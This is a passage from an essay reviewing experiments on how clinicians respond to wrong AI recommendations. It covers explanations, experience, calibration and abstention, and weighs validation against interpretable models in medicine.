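Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), used errors a model made by itself. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The other groups each saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, now an old model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

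The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. But when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. The figures on wrong diagnoses therefore only partly support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

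The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the plain diagnosis must have come mostly from the model's correct answers. The model was correct in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not, and radiologists were somewhat more likely to follow correct answers that came with reasoning. The reasoning still had an advantage after the team adjusted for whether the model was correct. It had no significant advantage in cases where the three kinds of output were all correct or all incorrect, though this comparison leaves out the cases in which the format mattered most.

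Radiologists did much worse with the ranked list, following its first diagnosis 80.0% of the time when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop considering anything that isn't on it. The result conflicts with the FDA's view that automation bias is more likely when software presents a single answer instead of several options, though that view might still hold for unranked lists.

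### The results on wrong advice

The experiments used different measures, so figures can only be compared within a row. A dash means the experiment did not provide the figure.

| Experiment | Explanation | No AI | Wrong advice, no explanation | Wrong advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues, score from 0 to 1 | Patient's features | 0.357 | 0.298 | 0.262 |
| Jacobs and colleagues, score from 0 to 1 | Prescribing rules | 0.357 | 0.298 | 0.327 |
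| Jabbour and colleagues, correct diagnoses | Highlighted X-ray | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Chest X-rays in 2022, correct diagnoses | Boxes | – | – | 23.6% |
| Chest X-rays in 2022, correct diagnoses | Typical X-ray | – | – | 26.1% |
| Festor and colleagues, unsafe doses stopped | Four explanations together | – | – | 83% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, wrong diagnoses not followed | Step-by-step reasoning | – | 69% | 70% |
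| Spitzer and colleagues, wrong diagnoses not followed | Ranked list of five | – | 69% | 20% |

Only the experiments by Jacobs and colleagues and by Jabbour and colleagues have results in every column. In both, clinicians were less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice, and no explanation changed that loss of accuracy by a statistically significant amount. The figures for Spitzer and colleagues cover only cases in which the explanation was also wrong, and the cases the model got wrong weren't the same in every format. A radiologist who didn't follow a wrong diagnosis may still have given a different wrong one.

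### Evidence from larger collections of studies

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did not outperform the better of the two working alone. The clinicians above fit this pattern. Spitzer and colleagues, for example, report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

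*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 health care studies. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 140 studies, most of which also report benefits, usually on short-term tasks rather than in patients' outcomes.

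Showing clinicians an explanation with a prediction often helps little more than showing the prediction alone. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

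*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* found a clear benefit from explanations when radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to X-rays with and without lesions, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without. Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%, so the explanations probably reduced false alarms. Some of these may have been the model's own false alarms, which would mean the explanations helped radiologists catch its errors, but the results can't confirm this because they average over right and wrong advice.

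One reason for the mixed results may be that people in experiments rarely get a chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. When participants found out whether their answers were right, explanations were associated with the person and the AI together performing better than either alone, but without this feedback, explanations were associated with the pair performing worse than the better of the two alone. The studies also differed in other ways, so feedback may not explain the difference, and the paper calls for experiments that vary it directly.

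If the finding holds, it helps explain the antidepressant results. Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, to stop clinicians from forming a general view of any model's accuracy. A doctor who uses the same software for a year could learn which of its explanations to distrust, if she finds out what happened to her patients.

### Experience and training

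The best evidence on the effect of experience comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

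| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was correct, so a test with only correct suggestions would not have shown the value of experience. Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after an incorrect suggestion.

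In the simulated intensive-care ward, junior doctors stopped 79% of unsafe doses and senior doctors stopped 83%, a difference that was not significant. The juniors asked for a second opinion far more often, in 70% of cases compared with 28% for the seniors. If these requests are included, the juniors stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe doses and the seniors 91%. An inexperienced recipient may therefore be reasonably safe if a senior colleague is available, but this is not always the case at night.

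Knowing about machine learning may not help clinicians catch wrong recommendations. Jacobs and colleagues found that clinicians who were not at all familiar with it chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who were extremely familiar. But clinicians with more familiarity scored lower on average. They seem to have doubted nearly all the recommendations, though they had good reason to doubt only one in three.

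In the trial in Pakistan, flawed advice did harm even though all the participants had received 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse, because it didn't include any. Festor and colleagues told all their doctors that the system had done well on past data but that nobody had tested it prospectively. This warning may have made the doctors more careful, but there was no unwarned group to compare them with.

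### Time and deciding first

None of these experiments varied how much time clinicians had. The doctors on the simulated ward took over five minutes per patient and caught most errors, while the physicians reading chest X-rays spent about 20 seconds on the advice and caught few. But the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case and still did worse with flawed advice, so time probably helps only if clinicians use it to check the advice.

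The intensive-care doctors had also committed to a dose before they saw the recommendation. The physicians in the 2022 experiment had looked at each X-ray first but had not recorded a diagnosis. People who have recorded an answer can see when the model disagrees with it, but people with only a vague impression can adjust it without noticing. The apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues are consistent with this, since showing people the model's formula was no longer harmful when they made their own estimates first.

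The comparison between the two medical experiments is weak, though, because the unsafe doses were extreme, while a wrong reading of an X-ray can be quite believable. A proper test would give clinicians the same cases and randomly assign them to decide before or after seeing the advice.

Having doctors decide before they see a recommendation could also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved physicians' accuracy if they arrived before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but hardly at all afterwards. In their meta-analysis, Liu and colleagues similarly found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. A hospital that made doctors decide first might therefore catch more of the model's errors but miss more of its good suggestions. This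 seems a good trade for a decision like discharge, where accepting a wrong recommendation can be dangerous and a doctor has to form an opinion anyway. It would make less sense for software meant to suggest rare diseases that the doctor might not think of.

An explanation may also help more if it gives the clinician something to check. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists described using one type of explanation to verify individual lesions, but it did not let them evaluate how the system turned the lesions into a cancer stage. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) reports that explanations designed for verification help readers check the X-ray itself. To catch an error, the reader has to look at the image again and also recognise that the recommendation is wrong.

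### Would clinicians do better or worse on a real ward?

Between a quarter and a half of the advice in the experiments was usually wrong, far more than a hospital would accept from real software. People who see errors this often have more reason to become suspicious, so the experiments probably overestimate the share of errors clinicians would catch when only one recommendation in 50 is wrong. Trust might also build up over a run of correct advice. Radiologists in the mammogram study saw 10 correct suggestions before the first wrong one, while a real user might see hundreds.

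Some of the errors were also unusually obvious. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme doses could have led them to overestimate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. The explanations in the study by Jabbour and colleagues were also meant to show obvious signs of bias, but they failed, and subtler signs would presumably have helped even less. In the 2022 X-ray experiment, however, experienced radiologists prepared the explanations for the wrong diagnoses. A real model might have drawn its boxes in less convincing places, so physicians might catch more of its errors.

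Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones, because a researcher can attach a wrong recommendation to an easy case that most clinicians would get right alone. A real model is more likely to fail on hard cases. If those cases are also hard for clinicians, clinicians will catch fewer of its errors than the experiments suggest. The ward doctor has an advantage because the model's error came from missing information that he can get by talking to the patient.

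Most of the experiments did not let clinicians gather more information about the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised evidence on language models comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks. A clinician reading a fixed case can't count the patient's breaths again, ask her daughter a question or wait two hours to see whether she improves. The experiments therefore underestimate how often clinicians catch wrong recommendations. The lack of consequences adds to the underestimate, since a participant who accepts a wrong answer in an online survey harms nobody. Many participants were also young, and the mammogram results suggest that older clinicians would catch more.

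Clinicians on a ward can examine a real patient, but interruptions, tiredness and a shortage of beds make it harder to check a recommendation. Participants in an experiment also know that somebody is studying their decisions. It is hard to say whether these influences outweigh the benefits of examining a real patient, and the answer probably varies between a quiet clinic and a busy emergency department.

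*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides a little evidence from real care. It reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that assisted consultations. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot from those of doctors who didn't, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. Copying the chatbot's assessments should have made the notes differ, so this is some evidence against wholesale copying. But the trial did not measure how doctors responded to wrong advice, and a doctor can accept a single wrong recommendation without her notes looking unusual.

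Researchers can't ethically plant dangerous errors in the care of real patients. They could instead have software record each recommendation, the doctor's decision and what happened to the patient, then look for errors afterwards. But they couldn't always tell whether a recommendation was wrong. If a doctor keeps a patient in hospital against the software's advice and the patient stays well, nobody can be sure that going home would have been unsafe.

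## Can evidence of overall accuracy replace review of the single case?

In experiments, clinicians missed many wrong recommendations, and explanations seldom helped them much. Some philosophers and lawyers therefore think medicine should focus less on explaining AI and more on testing it, as it does with drugs.

### The comparison with drugs

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. They use both because patients benefit. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, attribute the comparison between such drugs and medical AI to the philosopher Alex John London, among others. London argued in 2019 that less accurate models put patients at risk, and that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless they bring some benefit that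 makes up for their lower accuracy.

A convincing theory can also be wrong. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic surgery worked as well.

The other half of the argument is that current explanations can't establish that a single decision is sound. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) point out that nobody can guarantee in advance that an add-on explanation will approximate the model well for a particular patient, and that a tiny change in the input may produce a very different explanation. They say the user gains "ersatz understanding". Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretable models but largely agree about add-on explanations, and cite Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) among those who have made the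 point.

Babic and colleagues would rather have regulators ask for clinical trials that test how well software performs with its intended users, at least when the risks are high. A doctor could then treat the software as a "credence good", which people trust because somebody else has checked it. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, but its FDA approval gives them a reason to trust it.

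This reasoning doesn't work for software that qualifies for the Cures Act exception, because the FDA has not approved it. It is also weak for many regulated devices. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the market because their makers showed the devices were substantially equivalent to an existing one, usually without a clinical trial.

### Where the comparison breaks down

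Unlike a drug trial, which measures what happens to patients, a validation study often measures only how well a model's outputs match known answers. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, which tested a program that reads prostate biopsies, acknowledges that its results can't show whether pathologists would do better with the program's help.

Unlike the effect of an aspirin tablet, a model's accuracy can also depend on how a hospital works. The ward's network treats a missing lactate result as a good sign. At a hospital that orders lactate for everyone, a missing result might only mean that the laboratory lost the sample, so the same software could be wrong about the same kind of patient.

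When doctors prescribe a drug to patients unlike those in its trials, they often know something about the drug that helps them adjust. If the kidneys clear a drug from the blood, a doctor can lower the dose for someone with kidney failure, even if the trial excluded such patients. A doctor who knows only that a network was 95% accurate elsewhere has no similar basis for adjusting. The drug comparison is therefore a good argument for trusting a model on the kinds of patients, and under the working practices, for which it has been tested, but a much weaker argument for trusting it beyond them.

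### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models people can read instead of explaining ones they can't. She says readable models need not be less accurate, particularly when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or a blood result. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on the same data. Because the team could interpret the results, they could correct problems in the data, which improved accuracy much more than the choice of algorithm did.

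Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The algorithm that found these rules minimises

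share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, it adds a rule only when doing so reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

A short model is also easier to check for data errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one mistake in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. With three entries, it is about 3%. A judge can also see at once that the three rules ignore how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores it too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

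A readable model's explanation is faithful because it is the model itself, but a judge still can't tell from it whether this particular 19-year-old will be arrested. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw the whole formula were no better at catching its mistakes. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians became more confident with an interpretable system but not significantly more accurate, though a study that small could easily have missed a modest benefit.

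A readable model is also harder to define for images. Babic and colleagues expect that limiting developers to simple models would reduce accuracy on images and genetic sequences. Rudin thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. She also proposes that companies selling a black box should have to report how accurate the readable alternatives are, and this proposal is attractive whoever is right.

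### A less accurate model that doctors use better

Hatherley and colleagues argue that a readable model may serve patients better than a more accurate black box, because the benefit depends on how doctors use the model. Suppose doctors alone are right 85% of the time, a black box 95% and a readable model 92%. If doctors follow the black box for a random half of their patients, they are right 90% of the time. If they follow the readable model for a random nine-tenths, they are right 91.3% of the time.

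Doctors do ignore good advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists whose first answer was wrong adopted the AI's correct advice only 10% of the time (139 of 1,384 cases). This doesn't show that they would have accepted the advice from a readable model, though Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to reject algorithms that seemed opaque. But doctors who follow a readable model more often may also follow more of its mistakes.

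A trial could give one group of doctors the black box and another the readable model, then compare their patients' outcomes. Babic and colleagues also want software tested with its intended users, so the two camps disagree more about what the evidence will show than about what evidence they need. Babic and colleagues prefer readable models for some decisions, such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, because fairness requires clear rules in advance.

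### Why an average does not settle a case

Suppose a model is right about 95% of patients overall but only 70% of those in a group that makes up a tenth of the population. Among 1,000 patients, it makes 50 errors, 30 of them among the 100 patients in that group and 20 among the other 900. A doctor who doesn't know about the group should expect a 5% chance that a recommendation is wrong. A doctor who knows whether the patient is in the group should expect a 30% chance if so and about a 2% chance if not.

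Suppose also that the doctor alone is right 85% of the time in both groups. If he always follows the model, he gets 950 of the 1,000 patients right. If he follows it for the 900 and uses his own judgment for the 100, he gets 880 + 85 = 965 right. He can do this only if he can tell which patients belong to the weak group, and the overall figure of 95% doesn't help him do so.

### Calibrated probabilities

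A probability for each patient is more informative than one average for everybody, provided that it is calibrated. This means that

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = a,

where A is the model's probability and Y = 1 means that the patient deteriorates. Of all the patients with an estimate of 11%, 11% should deteriorate.

A calibrated estimate is still an average over everyone with the same estimate. Suppose 1,000 patients have an estimated 11% risk of deterioration, and 100 of them are confused. If 38% of the confused patients and 8% of the others deteriorate, the total is 38 + 72 = 110, so the estimate is calibrated. But a doctor who finds that a patient is confused should put the risk at 38%. Developers can also calibrate estimates within groups, which researchers call multicalibration, but only for groups they can identify in the data.

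Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested whether calibration is enough. Their 703 participants guessed the colour of a card from a pile of 65 after seeing 21 of the cards, then saw a calibrated probability from an AI and could change their guess. The team controlled which cards people saw, so that in some groups people's confidence matched the AI's poorly. When people's first guess was poor, those in the worst-matched group ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points less often than those in better-matched groups. Multicalibration across levels of people's own confidence recovered only about two points.

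Showing uncertainty also has costs. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 pharmacists to check whether photographs of pills matched the prescription. Half received plain advice from an AI, and half also saw a histogram of how sure it was:

| Situation | Correct without AI | Correct with plain advice | Correct with uncertainty shown |
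|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pills, AI advises rejecting | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI advises accepting | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pills, AI advises accepting | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pills, AI advises rejecting | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Lester and colleagues describe the histogram as a safeguard against advice to accept the wrong pills. That result comes from only two such cases per pharmacist, with about 25 correct decisions out of 30 with the histogram and 23 with plain advice. Overall, pharmacists were slightly more accurate with plain advice (94.2%) than with the histogram (93.1%), because the histogram made them reject more of the right pills. An average pharmacy fills about 1,215 prescriptions a week, so the histogram would lead to roughly 60 more needless rejections a week and perhaps one more dispensing error caught. The extra rejections may be worthwhile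 if a second look takes a minute and the wrong drug could be dangerous.

People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated model. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy over 50 rounds rose from 55% in the first 10 to 87% in the last 10. But they found out after every round whether they were right, whereas a doctor may never hear what happened to a discharged patient.

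An AI's stated confidence may also affect the judgment of the person checking it. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's, and that this could persist after the AI was gone. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists categorised some breast scans correctly but then, in 19.4% of those cases, changed the patient's management to fit a wrong risk estimate.

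### Similar patients and unusual patients

Software could also report its accuracy in similar patients, for example "correct for 70% of patients over 65 with no lactate result." But it is hard to choose which group to use. The woman on the ward is over 65, has pneumonia, has no lactate result and is confused, and the model's accuracy may differ in each of these groups. A narrower group resembles her more closely but contains fewer test patients. If the model was right about 14 of 20 such patients, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

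People may not make good use of accuracy figures. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8% of the time. They would probably have done much better by accepting every answer. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes an experiment in which clinicians saw an AI's performance figures but trusted the AI slightly less than a familiar score for strep throat. Both experiments used overall figures, so they don't show whether figures for similar patients would work better.

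The software can also warn that a patient is unlike those in the training data. It measures how far the patient's inputs are from those of past patients and gives the warning if the distance exceeds a limit. If developers set the limit so that 99% of ordinary patients fall within it, the other 1% will still trigger the warning. The recommendation may also be correct for an unusual patient, so the warning is a reason to check the recommendation but not enough to reject it.

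Patients who look ordinary are the more serious problem. The woman's recorded age, breathing rate and urea are all common in pneumonia, so she would trigger no warning. Patients at the hospital that orders lactate for everyone would not trigger one either, because their records would look familiar even though a missing lactate result now meant something else.

### Abstention

A model can also abstain when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers call this selective prediction, which *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) describes as answering fewer cases in return for a lower risk of error. In the earlier example, a model that abstained on the 100 patients in its weak group would be right in about 97.8% of the remaining cases. Fransen, Bosma and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway*, study a version in which the AI rules out cancer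 only on scans where it is highly confident.

Simulations of abstention often assume that doctors then decide as they would have without AI. The team that tested explanations of biased models on hospital clinicians has since tested this assumption. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have up to three conditions at once. These are the results for conditions that the AI mostly got wrong:

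| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI defers to them | 55% | 41% | 42% |

When the AI abstained, clinicians no longer gave the unneeded treatments that its wrong predictions had caused, but they still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken an abstention on a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though all of them had ticked a box confirming that it wasn't one. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments increased by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by two points among those who had.

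The abstentions were also unrealistically good. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones. A real model has to estimate when it is wrong. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested language models on psychiatric cases, and most of them gave a diagnosis in over 60% of the cases that experts considered to have too little evidence, even though they were allowed to abstain. One model that abstained more readily also abstained in nearly 60% of the cases with enough evidence.

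*Decide, Ask, or Defer* adds the option of asking for more information about the patient. This seems more promising for the ward than giving no answer, because asking whether the woman knew what day it was would have led the doctor to the fact that mattered.

### Reviewing the basis or deciding to trust

These aids let the doctor review part of the basis, namely the method and the evidence for it. He can use them to decide how much weight to give the 11%, but not to learn why this woman should be at low risk. If he discharges her because the model is well calibrated and has done well in similar patients, he has decided to trust it.

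That decision can be justified. If the model has outperformed doctors on patients like her, and he knows nothing relevant that it lacks, his own hunch is probably less reliable. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI surpasses doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge, doctors will have a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with it. But a model that outperforms doctors when both have only the recorded facts may not outperform a doctor who has also spoken to the patient.

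Trusting a model can also make it harder for a doctor to use evidence against its recommendation. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's advice, and suggests that participants probably assumed the system had been validated. A doctor who trusts a validated model still has to notice when a patient's case gives a reason not to follow the recommendation.

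A doctor who accepts the 11% because of the software's track record is relying primarily on the software. To qualify for the Cures Act exception, the software's maker must not intend doctors to rely on it this way. Such reliance may be sensible, but the patient's safety then depends on how well the software was tested, and a doctor with one patient and a noon deadline can't do that testing himself.
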